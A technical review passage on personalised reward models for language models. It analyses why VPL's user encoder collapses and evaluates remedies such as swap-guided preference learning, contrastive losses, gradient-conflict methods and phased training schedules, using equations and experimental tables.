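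Most of this gain came from the learned correlations rather than the choice of questions. Five adaptive questions worked about as well as six random ones when the system used the correlations. Without the correlations, results stayed close to the population average however many questions the system asked. Adaptive selection reduced the number of questions much less than in Poddar and colleagues' tasks, perhaps because almost any answer about one preference helps predict the others, whereas a choice on a pair that all users rank the same way doesn't help tell them apart. Bose and colleagues learned the correlations from simulated users' complete preference profiles, which ordinary comparison datasets don't contain.

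## Does training on swapped preferences prevent the collapse?

Kim and Kim presented swap-guided preference learning (SPL) at ICLR 2026 as a remedy for VPL's collapse. In their swap test, a working VPL encoder gave a real user and the swapped user roughly opposite means. SPL explicitly trains the encoder to do this.

SPL never collapsed in Kim and Kim's experiments, and it raised accuracy by about five percentage points on the four-type data. It is less clear how much of this gain comes from swapping, and a second research group found almost no gain.

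### The guidance loss

SPL keeps VPL's objective and adds a guidance loss. For each history, the encoder runs once on the user's real choices and once on the swapped ones. This gives two means, μ and μ_swap, and two log-variances, ℓ and ℓ_swap, where ℓ = ln s². The loss is

L = ½ · (1 + cos(μ, μ_swap)) + η · ½ · (1 − cos(ℓ, ℓ_swap)).

The cosine is the dot product of two vectors divided by the product of their lengths. It is 1 if they point in the same direction, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite directions. The loss is therefore lowest when the means point in opposite directions and the log-variances point in the same direction. Kim and Kim set η, the weight of the second term, to 0.1.

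Suppose a user's mean is (2, 1). If the encoder ignores the choices, the swapped user's mean is also (2, 1), so the cosine between the two means is 1 and the first term is 1. If the swapped mean is (−1, −2), the cosine is −0.8 and the term falls to 0.1. If the swapped mean is (−2, −1), the cosine is −1 and the term is 0.

It is also zero at (−0.2, −0.1), because the cosine doesn't depend on length. The guidance loss therefore doesn't stop the KL term from shrinking the means. If every dimension had a mean of +0.001 for the real user and −0.001 for the swapped one, the first term would be almost zero, but no dimension would be active.

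The loss is useful because it discourages the encoder from filling the mean with the topics of the user's questions, which stay the same when the choices are swapped. Suppose the first dimension of the mean records topic and the second records taste, and a user has a mean of (3, 1) while the swapped user has (3, −1). The cosine between the two means is 0.8, so the first term of the loss is 0.9. That term reaches zero only when the topic part is gone.

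Kim and Kim multiply the guidance loss by λ = 0.00001, so it adds at most 0.000011 to a total loss of roughly 0.7. It may still affect training, as may the similarly small KL term, because of how AdamW scales updates.

### A flow that separates choices from background

VPL describes each user with a bell-shaped distribution whose dimensions are independent. SPL draws a vector z₀ from such a distribution and then transforms it with a flow, a series of reversible steps that can produce more complicated distributions, such as ones with several peaks.

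To guide the flow, the encoder outputs an additional vector c, called the context. SPL computes it for the real and the swapped history and splits it into two parts:

c_d = ½ · (c − c_swap) and c_s = ½ · (c + c_swap).

If c is (3, 1) and c_swap is (−1, 1), then c_d is (2, 0) and c_s is (1, 1). Exchanging the real and swapped users turns c_d into (−2, 0) and leaves c_s unchanged. This follows from the arithmetic, so it holds even for an untrained encoder.

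Each step of the flow then computes

z_k = shift_k(z_{k−1}, c_d) + scale_k(z_{k−1}, c_s) · z_{k−1}.

Small neural networks compute the shift and scale. Within a step, the shift and scale for each dimension depend only on the earlier dimensions of z_{k−1}. This makes it easy to compute the probability density of the final vector, which the KL term requires. SPL uses two steps, which gave 62.21% accuracy on the four-type data, compared with 60.58% for one step and 61.92% for four.

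An ordinary inverse autoregressive flow gives the whole context to both the shift and scale networks. SPL gives the shift network only c_d, the part of the context that depends on the user's choices, and gives the scale network the background. If the encoder's context ignores the choices, c_d is zero and the shift network gets no information from it about the user. Topics can still influence the final vector through z₀ and the scale.

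### How the decoder uses the vector

VPL's decoder joins the user vector to the answer's embedding. SPL instead uses the user vector to compute a multiplier and an offset for each dimension of the embedding, then scores the modified embedding. Kim and Kim call this adaptive latent conditioning.

Suppose an embedding has one dimension for detail and one for correctness, and the reward is their sum after each is multiplied by the user's multiplier for it. Answer A exceeds answer B by 2 in detail and by 1 in correctness. For a user with multipliers of (1, 1), the reward difference is 3. For a user who dislikes detail but still values correctness, with multipliers of (−1, 1), it is −1.

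Multiplication may also help the encoder and decoder start learning together. If a decoder only added a score based on the user vector, it would add the same amount to both answers, which would cancel out when they were compared. VPL's decoder must learn to make the user vector's effect depend on the answer, whereas multiplication does this from the start. Kim and Kim found that this part of SPL raised accuracy early in training.

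They also expect the decoder to rely less on the user vector when the user's tastes are uncertain. However, the decoder receives only the vector, not its variance, so it can do this only if uncertain users have recognisably different vectors. They support this claim only with accuracy figures, which don't show whether the multipliers change with uncertainty.

### What the error bound shows

Kim and Kim justify splitting the context with a bound on how far the model departs from perfect mirroring. Under perfect mirroring, the probability that a user chooses A over B equals the probability that the swapped user chooses B over A. Let δ be the difference between these probabilities, and let Δr(z) = r(A, z) − r(B, z). Then

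|δ| ≤ ¼ · |Δr(z) + Δr(−z)| + ¼ · L_r · ‖z + z_swap‖.

Here z and z_swap are the final vectors after the flow, and L_r limits how quickly the reward difference can change with z. The first term measures how far the decoder departs from mirroring, and the second measures how far z and z_swap are from being exact opposites.

In an ordinary flow, background information can reach the shift and choice information can reach the scale, which adds two amounts to the limit on the second term. SPL's flow removes both by splitting the context, so its limit is the same or lower.

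The proof assumes that:

- the reward difference and the shift and scale networks change smoothly with their inputs, and the scale has an upper limit;
- the random noise in the swapped user's vector is the exact opposite of the noise in the real user's;
- both flows have the same limits on smoothness and scale and start equally far from perfect mirroring;
- the same limit on the decoder's departure from mirroring applies to both.

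The result compares upper limits on the error, so the actual error with SPL's flow could still be larger. It also concerns a user and that user's mirror image, not two real users.

Perfect mirroring is not desirable when users share some tastes. In the simplified reward model from earlier, r(A, z) = a(A) + z · b(A), the sum Δr(z) + Δr(−z) equals 2Δa, which is zero only if the users' shared taste favours neither answer. If everyone prefers A, with Δa = 3 and Δb = 0, the model gives A a probability of 95% for both the real and the swapped user. The mirroring error δ is then large, at 0.90, even though the prediction is right for every real user.

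SPL avoids part of this problem because it never trains the decoder to predict a swapped user's choices. Swapped histories only pass through the encoder and supply the split context, so the decoder can still learn tastes that everyone shares.

### Results on simulated users

The table shows the share of choices that each method predicted correctly, averaged over three training runs.

| Data | Language model | Single reward | VPL | SPL |
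|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pets | Llama-3.2-3B | 57.48% | 99.67% | 100% |
| Pets | Llama-3.1-8B | 60.74% | 75.33% | 100% |
| Two types | Llama-3.2-3B | 62.25% | 62.37% | 63.28% |
| Two types | Llama-3.1-8B | 62.59% | 62.66% | 63.71% |
| Four types | Llama-3.2-3B | 57.07% | 57.03% | 61.56% |
| Four types | Llama-3.1-8B | 57.40% | 57.14% | 62.21% |

The improvement on the four-type data is too large to be due to chance. With 12,084 test examples, the standard error of each accuracy is about 0.45 points, and SPL was more accurate than a single reward by 4.5 points with one language model and 4.8 with the other. Kim and Kim's plots for the larger model also show the user types in clearly separate groups.

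The gain of about one point on the two-type data is less certain. With 6,042 test examples, each accuracy has a standard error of about 0.6 points. The small spread between training runs does not reflect this uncertainty.

SPL may have had little room to improve on these data. In *CoPL*, Choi, Cho and colleagues (2025) built their own version of the two-type data with 10,000 simulated users. Even an "oracle" model, which they gave extra information, reached only 64.53% with a small Gemma language model. If the best achievable result in Kim and Kim's experiment was similar, SPL achieved about half of the possible gain. This is only a rough estimate because the two experiments used different datasets and language models.

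SPL also worked at all three values of β that Kim and Kim tried, from 3×10⁻⁷ to 3×10⁻⁵. On the four-type data, its accuracy ranged from 61.52% to 61.62% with the smaller language model and from 61.92% to 62.46% with the larger one. Between 77% and 96% of SPL's dimensions were active, whereas VPL had no active dimensions. Even the largest β is very small, so these results do not show how SPL would perform under a strong KL penalty.

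In another test, Kim and Kim flipped 25% of the preference pairs in the four-type data. SPL's accuracy with the smaller language model barely changed, from 61.56% to 61.41%. If they had also flipped a quarter of the choices that the model had to predict at test time, its accuracy would have been about 56%, so they probably did not flip those choices. It is unclear whether they flipped choices in the test histories. If they did not, the test shows that SPL can learn from noisy training data, but it does not show that SPL can interpret a new user's mistakes.

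SPL takes slightly more GPU time and memory to train than VPL. On the four-type data, training with the smaller language model took 13.59 GPU hours for SPL and 13.36 for VPL. With the larger model, it took 23.95 and 23.79. Peak memory was about 0.4 GB higher for SPL with either model. SPL creates the swapped history by exchanging the existing embeddings of the chosen and rejected answers, so the language model doesn't have to process that history separately.

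### Which parts of SPL prevent the collapse?

In their conference slides, Kim and Kim write that using swapped pairs as a learning signal "prevents posterior collapse". They tested every combination of SPL's three parts on the four-type data with the 8-billion-parameter model.

| Parts added to VPL | Accuracy | Active units |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.14% | 0% |
| Guidance loss | 57.18% | 0% |
| Decoder conditioning | 56.95% | 0% |
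| Guidance loss and conditioning | 56.87% | 0% |
| Flow with split context | 59.10% | 11% |
| Flow and guidance loss | 62.14% | 94% |
| Flow and conditioning | 62.08% | 93% |
| All three | 62.21% | 96% |

Every version without the flow collapsed, including the two with the guidance loss. The flow alone gained about two points, and adding either the conditioning or the guidance loss gained another three. With both the flow and the conditioning, the guidance loss added only 0.13 points, which could easily be chance.

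The table also gives good evidence that SPL's gain comes from information about the user rather than from a better decoder. When the encoder had collapsed, the new decoder was no better than a single reward.

The guidance loss mattered much more with the 3-billion-parameter model. Removing it from SPL lowered accuracy from 61.56% to 58.53%, but the share of active units only fell from 82% to 79%. Its main effect there was therefore to make the vectors more useful rather than to keep them active. Without the guidance loss, many active dimensions may have encoded topics, but this explanation is untested because Kim and Kim did not measure how much of the variation came from user types.

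Adding only the guidance loss to VPL with this smaller model made 46% of the dimensions active but raised accuracy by just half a point, to 57.56%. Kim and Kim accept that the loss has a modest effect by itself. They attribute this to the bell-shaped distribution, which has only one peak, and say they designed the loss to guide the flow.

This explanation is not fully convincing, because the distribution describes the uncertainty about one user, not the whole population. Four types of user can have four different means even if each user's distribution has one peak. Several peaks are useful mainly when a user's history fits more than one type. The flow may instead help because its shift is designed to depend on the user's choices.

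Including the guidance loss mattered more than its exact weight. With the smaller model, accuracy stayed between 60.90% and 61.56% as λ rose from 0.00001 to 0.001, but fell to 59.74% when λ was 0.000001. Raising η from 0.1 to 1 changed accuracy by less than half a percentage point.

With a quarter of the pairs flipped, removing the conditioning lowered the smaller model's accuracy from 61.41% to 58.08%, although 80% of the dimensions remained active. When Kim and Kim also removed the guidance loss, leaving only the flow, the model collapsed completely. The flow therefore doesn't reliably prevent collapse by itself.

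SPL still uses swapping without the guidance loss, because its flow uses the swapped history to split the context. Kim and Kim tested how much the split matters by replacing their flow with an ordinary one.

| Method, on the four-type data | Llama-3.2-3B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| VPL with an ordinary flow | 58.01% | 58.65% |
| SPL with an ordinary flow | 59.50% | 60.56% |
| SPL with the split context | 61.56% | 62.21% |

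The split context added about two points, which is the best evidence that swapping contributes to SPL's accuracy. The first row has no swapping, but it also lacks the decoder conditioning, so comparing against it doesn't isolate the effect of swapping. That conditioning added three points to the split flow with the larger model.

The experiments lack one control, an ordinary flow with the conditioning but without the guidance loss. If this control matched SPL, swapping would be unnecessary. That seems unlikely because the same model with the guidance loss reached only 60.56% accuracy, although the guidance loss could in principle interfere with an ordinary flow. If the control reached about 60% without collapsing, we could credit swapping with some extra accuracy but not with preventing the collapse.

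### Why mirrored vectors need not separate users

An encoder can satisfy the guidance loss without learning how users differ. Suppose everyone likes clear answers, but half of users like detail and half dislike it. An encoder could ignore detail and output only how much clearer the chosen answers are than the rejected ones, on average. Its output is about +1 for every real user and −1 for every swapped user. The means are exact opposites, so the first term of the guidance loss is zero, but the encoder cannot tell users who like detail from those who dislike it.

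Such an encoder could even have active units, because some histories contain pairs with larger differences in clarity than others.

User encoders often take the difference between chosen and rejected answers as input. *Federated Variational Preference Alignment with Gumbel-Softmax Prior for Personalized User Preferences* (2026) gives the difference between the two answers' embeddings as an example of what its encoder extracts. Lee and colleagues combine this difference with the average of the two embeddings, much as SPL separates what changes under swapping from what stays the same. But their encoder passes both through the same network, so its output need not reverse when the answers are swapped.

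Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) prove in *Using Context Is Not Enough* that exact reversal can be built into a model. Their method stores a user's history as a small change to the reward model's weights, computed by adding up the differences between chosen and rejected answers. Swapping every choice in the history exactly reverses the effect of this change on the reward difference between any two answers. The proof would hold even if all users had the same tastes.

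In SPL, the guidance loss compares each user only with a copy of that user whose preferences are swapped, so only the prediction loss trains the model to tell real users apart. The guidance loss can help by making the encoder respond to users' choices, but the training data must show which of those choices distinguish users.

Another difficulty is that swapped users reject what everyone likes. In the full Pets data, a cat lover ranks the animals as bird, cat, dog, rabbit, and a dog lover ranks them as bird, dog, cat, rabbit. Swapping the cat lover's choices gives rabbit, dog, cat, bird. The two real users disagree on one of the six pairs, but the swapped user disagrees with the cat lover on all six. An encoder can therefore separate the cat lover from the swapped user by whether they like birds, which doesn't help it recognise a dog lover.

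The problem disappears if histories contain only disputed pairs, as in Poddar and colleagues' Pets data, where swapping a cat lover's choices gives a dog lover's. If Kim and Kim kept this design, SPL's 100% on Pets shows how well it works when swapped users resemble real ones. But swapped users don't have to be realistic for SPL to help, since it gained more on the four-type data, where no real user matches a swapped one, than on the two-type data.

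A more realistic swap would reverse only the choices on which users disagree. Wang and colleagues did something similar when testing how models respond to reversed choices. They kept a modified history only if it matched at least one simulated user and every matching user would make the opposite choice on the test pair. This filter requires knowing the possible users in advance. With real people, a developer could instead reverse choices only on pairs where many users have disagreed, provided enough people had judged the same pairs.

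### An independent test

Wang and colleagues also tested SPL against their own method, using smaller language models and histories of four comparisons. The table shows accuracy averaged over three training runs. The MRM method adapts a small set of parameters to each user's history.

| Method | Two types, Qwen2.5-0.5B | Two types, Llama-3.2-1B | Four types, Qwen2.5-0.5B | Four types, Llama-3.2-1B |
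|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single reward | 49.88% | 49.92% | 58.35% | 58.47% |
| VPL | 50.16% | 50.24% | 57.73% | 58.57% |
| SPL | 52.68% | 50.60% | 58.80% | 59.20% |
| MRM | 69.55% | 70.71% | 59.40% | 62.29% |
| Wang and colleagues' method | 75.40% | 74.48% | 64.00% | 64.60% |

SPL was 0.5 to 2.8 points more accurate than a single reward model. The largest gain was the least reliable, because SPL's accuracy in that setting had a standard deviation of 2 points across runs.

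The result on the two-type data is surprising because these data should suit SPL. The single reward's accuracy of almost exactly 50% suggests that the two types disagreed on every pair, as in Poddar and colleagues' original data. In that case, swapping one type's choices gives exactly the other type's. With the same number of comparisons, MRM reached about 70% and Wang and colleagues' own method about 75%, so the histories also contained enough information to tell the types apart.

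On PersonalLLM, SPL predicted about 50% of users' choices with both language models, which is no better than guessing, while Wang and colleagues' method predicted 61% to 63%. Each simulated user in this dataset combines the scores of ten existing reward models with their own weights. Users therefore vary more gradually than in the other datasets, which have two or four types of user.

Wang and colleagues did not replicate Kim and Kim's experiment exactly. They had 7,516 training examples for the two-type data, compared with Kim and Kim's 55,636, and drew the histories from a pool of 100 questions instead of 16, which makes the questions harder to memorise. SPL may therefore need more data, longer histories or a smaller pool of questions than it had in this test.

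The test may also have been unfavourable to encoders in general. VPL scored only 50% on the two-type data, whereas Poddar and colleagues had reached 74.75% with the older GPT-2 and a similar number of examples. Their histories were twice as long, but a single disputed pair should already reveal much about a user's type. Wang and colleagues used the original authors' code and tuning guidelines, so these methods may be sensitive to details of training. Because SPL builds on VPL, whatever stopped VPL from working may also have affected SPL.

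A useful replication would first reproduce Kim and Kim's result in their original setting, then separately vary the number of training examples, the length of the histories and the size of the question pool. It should also include the missing control and measure accuracy with another user's vector.

### Use in later work

*VISTA* adds SPL's guidance loss to a VPL-style model and applies it to survey answers from real people. For each question, its encoder receives only the statement the user agreed with, such as "religion is important in my life". Swapping replaces that statement with its opposite, and the encoder has to learn that the two are opposed. Nine of the 226 questions in its World Values Survey data have three possible answers, so an answer to one of these questions has no single opposite.

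On these data, *VISTA*'s predictions were 8.7 points more accurate with a user's own vector than with another user's. The gap was 6.6 points for PAL, a method that describes each user as a mixture of learned prototypes and doesn't use swapping. *VISTA*'s encoder did not collapse, but swapping alone may not explain its 8.7-point gap, because the method also refines each user's vector with 100 steps of gradient descent on that user's answers.

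## Do contrastive losses and training schedules separate users?

SPL trains an encoder to distinguish each user from an invented opposite. A contrastive loss trains it to distinguish real users from one another, which is closer to what a reward model needs. Because this loss acts on the encoder without passing through the decoder, it could in principle break the deadlock in which neither network improves until the other does.

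### How a contrastive loss works

The developer splits each user's comparisons into two sets, and the encoder turns each set into a vector, giving a and b. Training pulls a and b together and pushes them away from the vectors of other users in the same batch, the group of examples the model processes in one training step.

A common version is InfoNCE, which *Where Does Authorship Signal Emerge in Encoder-Based Language Models?* (2026) describes for encoders that recognise authors by their writing. For user i, the loss is

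L_i = −ln [ exp(cos(a_i, b_i)/τ) / Σ_j exp(cos(a_i, b_j)/τ) ],

where the sum runs over every user j in the batch, including i. The temperature τ sets how strongly the loss reacts to small differences in similarity. The fraction works like the probability of a correct answer in a multiple-choice test, in which the encoder has one set of a user's comparisons and must pick out that user's other set.

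Suppose a batch has three users and τ = 0.5. The first user's a has a cosine of 0.8 with the same user's b, 0.2 with the second user's b and −0.4 with the third's. The exponentials of these cosines divided by τ are 4.95, 1.49 and 0.45, so the fraction is 4.95/6.89, or 0.72, and the loss is 0.33. If the encoder had collapsed, all three cosines would be equal, so the fraction would be 1/3 and the loss 1.10. Training averages this loss over all three users.

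Training pushes a user's vector away from each wrong vector in proportion to that vector's exponential term in the loss. Here it pushes the first user away from the second about three times as hard as from the third, because the second user's vector is more similar to the first's.

Like SPL's guidance loss, this version depends only on the vectors' directions, so it does not stop the KL term from shrinking them all towards zero.

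### Users with the same taste

The loss pushes each user's vector away from every other user's, even when their tastes are identical. Suppose the first two users in the batch share a taste and the third has the opposite one. An encoder that records only taste gives the first two the same vector and the third its opposite, for an average loss of 0.48. An encoder that spaces the three users evenly has an average loss of 0.09. Training therefore favours the second encoder, although the difference it adds between the first two users is unrelated to their tastes.

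Larger batches make this worse. With 1,024 users, half of each type, a collapsed encoder has a loss of ln 1024, or 6.93. Identifying every user's type correctly lowers the loss only to about ln 512, or 6.24. The encoder can remove the rest only by recognising individuals. This doesn't have to hurt predictions, because a vector with hundreds of dimensions can encode both taste and identity. But the decoder then has to find the few directions that encode taste.

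One answer is to change which vectors the loss pulls together. *SimPersona* (2026), which models online shoppers, matches each shopper with others by finding ten who look at similar products, then keeping the three whose browsing style is closest. The loss still pushes each shopper away from everyone else in the batch, so it can separate some like-minded shoppers. A reward model could match users who agree on disputed pairs, if enough of them have judged the same pairs.

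*Instruction-aware User Embedding via Synergistic Language and Representation Modeling* (Gao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) pulls each user's vector towards the vector of a written statement about that user, such as a preference for expensive restaurants. Users who share a preference then move towards similar points. A language model guesses these statements from the user's payment records and other data, so the accuracy of its guesses limits the accuracy of the vectors.

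### Topics instead of tastes

An encoder can also pass the multiple-choice test by matching topics. If one user mostly asks about cooking and another about programming, the encoder can easily tell their comparisons apart without looking at which answers they chose. *Leveraging Multilingual Training for Authorship Representation* (2025) describes the same shortcut in models that recognise authors, who tend to return to the same themes.

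Authorship researchers have found ways to make the shortcut less useful. *AuthorMix* (2026) pulls together texts by one author on different topics and pushes apart texts by different authors on the same topic. *Explainable Disentangled Representation Learning for Generalizable Authorship Attribution* (2026) searches for texts by other authors that use similar words. For a reward model, the equivalent would be to draw a user's two sets of comparisons from different subjects and compare the user with others who answered the same questions.

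Identifying a user is also a different task from predicting what the user likes. *PrefGen* (Mo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) trained simple classifiers on the internal states of a model given users' image preferences. Classifiers trained on the middle layers picked the correct user out of 300 about 19 times as often as chance, compared with 12 times for the top four layers. But the top four layers were best for separating images a user liked from images the same user disliked.

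The shortcut does little harm where topics help with the final task. In *Building a User Foundation Model for the Open Web*, Vernier, Barlier and colleagues (2026) at the advertising company Teads split each person's browsing history at a random point and trained an encoder to match the two parts. In batches of 1,024 people, the contrastive loss fell to 1.64, compared with about 7.6 for an encoder that cannot tell histories apart. A handful of tastes could not explain such a large drop, so the encoder must have recognised much more specific browsing habits.

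Those habits help predict clicks on advertisements. Without this first stage of training, the score for click prediction fell from 0.0547 to 0.0467. But this stage also taught the encoder to fill in hidden parts of the history, and Vernier and colleagues did not test the contrastive loss alone. In a seven-day live test, adding the encoder's vectors to the company's existing system raised the click rate by 2.13%, but that gain also reflects the whole encoder.

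In *Self-supervised User Profile Generation for Personalization*, Ju, Qiu and colleagues (2026) give a clearer breakdown for user representations written as text. They train a language model to write a profile from a user's history, and a second model judges the profile in two ways. It should use the profile to rank the user's next item above items from eight other users, and use that item to rank the user's profile above those of eight others. The table shows accuracy on a task about researchers' papers and one about choosing topic labels.

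| What the final model received | Papers | Topic labels |
|---|---|---|
| Profile from an untrained writer | 65.2% | 71.3% |
| Profile trained only to be identifiable from the item | 79.0% | 88.3% |
| Profile trained only to predict the item | 79.9% | 88.6% |
| Profile trained on both | 80.9% | 89.4% |
| The user's 15 latest items, without a profile | 80.3% | 88.8% |

Contrastive training clearly improved prediction here, and training profiles to predict behaviour worked slightly better than training them to be identifiable. But the best profiles barely beat the raw history. Ju and colleagues note that both tasks depend on the range of a user's topics. A topic-matching profile would capture that range, but it could help much less in choosing between two answers to the same prompt.

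With harder comparisons, which used profiles of users with similar topics, accuracy rose to 89.9% on the topic labels but fell to 80.1% on the papers.

### A user's own swapped history

Another way to block the topic shortcut would be to add the user's own swapped history to the batch as a hard negative, a wrong answer that closely resembles the right one. Both histories contain the same questions, so only the choices distinguish them. This is a proposal, not an established method. Kim and Kim use swapped histories in their guidance loss and flow, but not as negatives in InfoNCE. *User Invariant Preference Learning for Multi-Behavior Recommendation* (2025) takes its negatives from the same user, but it contrasts the user's stable tastes with those specific to one type of behaviour.

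In the batch of three, an encoder that ignores choices gives b and its swapped copy the same cosine with a, 0.8. Including the copy raises the first user's loss from 0.33 to 0.87. If the encoder responds to choices and the copy's cosine with a is −0.8, the loss rises only to 0.36.

As with the guidance loss, the encoder could still recognise the swapped copy because it rejects what everyone likes. Suppose one output dimension records topic and another records a liking for clear answers. The first user might be at (1, 1), a second user with different topics at (−1, 1), and the first user's swapped copy at (1, −1). The first user's vector then has a cosine of 0 with both of the others. It differs from the second user's vector only in topic, and from the swapped copy's only in the liking for clear answers. Both real users like clear answers, and they may have the same taste in everything else.

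A stricter test would use another user's real choices on the same questions. Both sets of choices then cover the same topics and reflect the preferences everyone shares, so only the users' disagreements can separate them. With real people, a developer would need many users to answer the same survey, and should leave out pairs whose answers agree.

### Vectors that the decoder does not use

A contrastive loss on the encoder does not train the decoder, so a loss that only spreads user vectors apart could leave accuracy unchanged. VPL's vectors varied widely on Kim and Kim's two-type data without improving its predictions.

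*Premier* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) learns a vector for each user from images the user likes. A small network called an adapter combines this vector with the prompt to steer an image generator. Without a separating loss, the system learned only generic preferences and produced similar images for different users. *Premier* therefore adds a loss that pushes apart the adapter's outputs for different users, rather than the user vectors.

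They tested the system on 50 new users with eight liked images each. An automatic judge rated how well the generated images matched each user's tastes. The average score was 0.450 without the loss and 0.689 with it, compared with 0.395 for the unpersonalised generator. According to this judge, which is a model standing in for the users, the loss made the images match users' tastes better and not merely vary more.

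In a smaller test with 20 users, reducing one of the loss's two weights from 0.1 to 0.01 lowered the score from 0.70 to 0.56, and raising it to 1 lowered the score to 0.67. Wang and colleagues explain that too large a weight makes the system prioritize separating users over matching their preferences.

A reward model could similarly be trained with a loss that pushes apart the reward differences it predicts for two users on the same pair of answers. This would help on disputed pairs, but on all other pairs it would make the model predict disagreements that don't exist. A developer would have to limit the loss to pairs on which users are known to differ.

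### Contrastive losses in reward models

Some personalised reward models use a contrastive loss that does not compare users. *Learning User Preferences for Image Generation Models* (Mo, Ba and colleagues, 2025) contrasts images that a user likes with images that the same user dislikes. Its loss has the form −ln σ(score of liked image − score of disliked image), much like the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss. *Test-Time Personalization* (2026) contrasts candidate answers. Removing its contrastive loss reduced performance by 2.83%, the smallest effect of any part the paper tested.

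*Steerable Pluralistic Policy Alignment from Anonymized Crowd Feedback* (2026) trains reward models for simulated control tasks with a triplet loss, which requires a vector to be closer to one from the same user than to one from a different user. The resulting models predicted new users' preferences more accurately than VPL did, but this comparison is between whole methods and doesn't isolate the effect of the loss. The paper also reports that VPL suffered posterior collapse in two environments, but there the encoder produced invalid numbers and training broke down, which is a different failure from an encoder settling at the prior.

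Liu (2025) tested a contrastive loss on VPL directly in *Personalization of Large Language Models for Diverse User Preferences*, a small undergraduate project at the University of Hong Kong. Liu trained VPL with GPT-2 on two simulated users, one who favored helpfulness and one who favored honesty. Liu kept only pairs on which the two users disagreed, which left 30,896 training pairs and 423 test pairs per user. Each user history contained eight comparisons from a pool of 100.

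| Method | Training runs | Accuracy (± standard deviation) |
|---|---|---|
| Single reward | 3 | 47.3% ± 0.5 |
| VPL | 3 | 57.4% ± 10.9 |
| VPL with Liu's sampling schedule | 6 | 73.4% ± 0.9 |

Two of the three ordinary VPL runs stayed below 50% throughout training, so the third must have exceeded 72% for the average to reach 57.4%. Only the random seed differed between runs, yet VPL either worked about as well as in Poddar and colleagues' GPT-2 experiment or failed completely. Because one run succeeded, the histories and the objective must have been good enough, which supports the view that collapse depends on the path of training.

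In both failed runs, one user's accuracy rose as the other's fell. Liu suspected that conflict between the users was blocking progress. However, any model whose predictions don't depend on the user will show this pattern on pairs the users disagree on, so it is a good sign of collapse but does not identify the cause.

Liu then added a contrastive loss and retrained the model on one of the failing seeds. For every two histories in a batch, this loss subtracts the cosine between the encoder's means if they come from the same user and adds it if they come from different users:

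L = −Σ_same cos(μ_i, μ_j) + Σ_different cos(μ_i, μ_j).

The setting suited a contrastive loss, since there were no like-minded users to push apart. But the loss fell quickly and then levelled off, accuracy hardly improved, and plots showed the two users' vectors only slightly further apart. Because the encoder never separated the users well, we cannot tell from this run whether the decoder would have used better-separated vectors.

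The experiment was also a single run, with one loss weight and only eight histories per batch. Even if the loss had halved the failure rate from two in three, a single run would still have had a one-in-three chance of failing. The result shows that the loss doesn't reliably prevent failure in this setup, but it may still make failure less likely.

### Reducing conflict between gradients

Liu also tried two methods for training a model on conflicting goals. Both compute a separate gradient g for each user, the direction in which to change the model's parameters, and then combine the two. PCGrad checks whether the gradients partly oppose each other (g₁ · g₂ < 0). If they do, it removes the opposing part from each, for example

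g₁′ = g₁ − (g₁ · g₂ / ‖g₂‖²) · g₂,

and adds the results. MGDA looks for the step that most helps whichever user gains least from it. With either method, training still failed and the two users' accuracies kept moving in opposite directions.

Liu suggests that the random draw of z makes the gradients too unpredictable for these methods. Another reason may be that opposed users' gradients can have no direction in common. Suppose the model has one parameter for the reward that both users share and another for how much the reward depends on the user vector. If the model ignores the vector, two opposed users might have gradients of (1, 0) and (−1, 0), and both methods would return a step of zero.

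Once the model starts using the vector, the gradients might be (1, 0.1) and (−1, 0.1). PCGrad then gives a step of about (0, 0.4), twice as large as the ordinary sum. These methods might therefore speed up learning in a model that already distinguishes users, but they cannot make a model start distinguishing them.

### Introducing users one at a time

Changing how often each user appeared in training worked much better. Liu divides training into phases that each focus on one user. In each phase, examples come from upcoming users, the current user, and earlier users in the ratio 1 : 2 : 4. Earlier users get the most weight so that the model does not forget them.

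All six runs succeeded, with three seeds for each order of the two users. They used an eighth as many passes through the data, and training took 1 hour 9 minutes instead of 4 hours 24 minutes. They were about as accurate as the one ordinary run that succeeded, so the schedule seems to make training succeed reliably but not raise the best achievable accuracy.

Chance is an unlikely explanation, but the main comparison does not rule it out. If the schedule made no difference and two of the nine runs were going to fail anyway, both failures would fall among the three ordinary runs one time in twelve. Liu mentions that further ordinary runs failed in similar ways, which makes chance less likely.

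The reason the schedule worked is less clear. The ratio of current-user to waiting-user examples is 2:1 in the first phase, and the ratio of finished-user to current-user examples is 4:2 in the second. With only two users, the first user therefore supplies two-thirds of the examples in both phases, and the schedule as described is a constant uneven mix. The imbalance may have let the model fit one user's taste, so most of the remaining errors were on the other user's examples. Training on a fixed 2:1 mix without phases would test this.

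An uneven mix is unlikely to fix collapse in general, since VPL did not work for users with rare preferences in Zhao and colleagues' unbalanced data. Kim and Kim also saw VPL collapse with newer language models, up to four types of user and many pairs on which the types agree, and Liu's study does not cover those conditions.

The schedule would also be hard to apply to a real population. With 1,000 users, it would need 1,000 phases, and in most of them a single user would supply two-sevenths of the examples, so that person's few comparisons would be repeated many times. Introducing users in like-minded groups would require far fewer phases, but the developer would first have to know who is like-minded, which is what the encoder is supposed to learn.

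## Do other kinds of user representation avoid the collapse?

SPL, contrastive losses and Liu's schedule all keep VPL's encoder and its prior. Other methods change the user representation itself. Some fit a few weights for each user, some represent each user as a mix of typical users, some link users in a graph, and some describe each user in words. Most of these designs have no prior, so posterior collapse in the strict sense cannot happen, but their scores can still end up the same for every user.

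### Weights on shared reward functions

Reward factorisation writes each user's reward as a weighted sum:

r_u(A) = w_u1 · φ_1(A) + w_u2 · φ_2(A) + … + w_uK · φ_K(A).

All users share the functions φ_1 to φ_K, and each user's K weights are their representation. One function might score detail and another politeness, but the functions are learned in training and may not have such clear meanings.

*LoRe* (Bose, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) fits the functions and the weights together, using embeddings from an existing reward model. Each user's weights must be zero or positive and add up to 1. To add a new user, the developer keeps the functions fixed and fits only the K weights to that user's comparisons.

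The ban on negative weights matters most when LoRe has only one function, such as one that scores detail. The weights must add up to 1, so every user has a weight of exactly 1 and LoRe becomes a single reward model. Dropping the rule about the sum still wouldn't let users have opposite preferences, because a positive weight can make a preference stronger or weaker but can't reverse it. If negative weights were allowed, a user with a weight of −1 would prefer the concise answer, while a user with a weight of +1 would prefer the detailed one.

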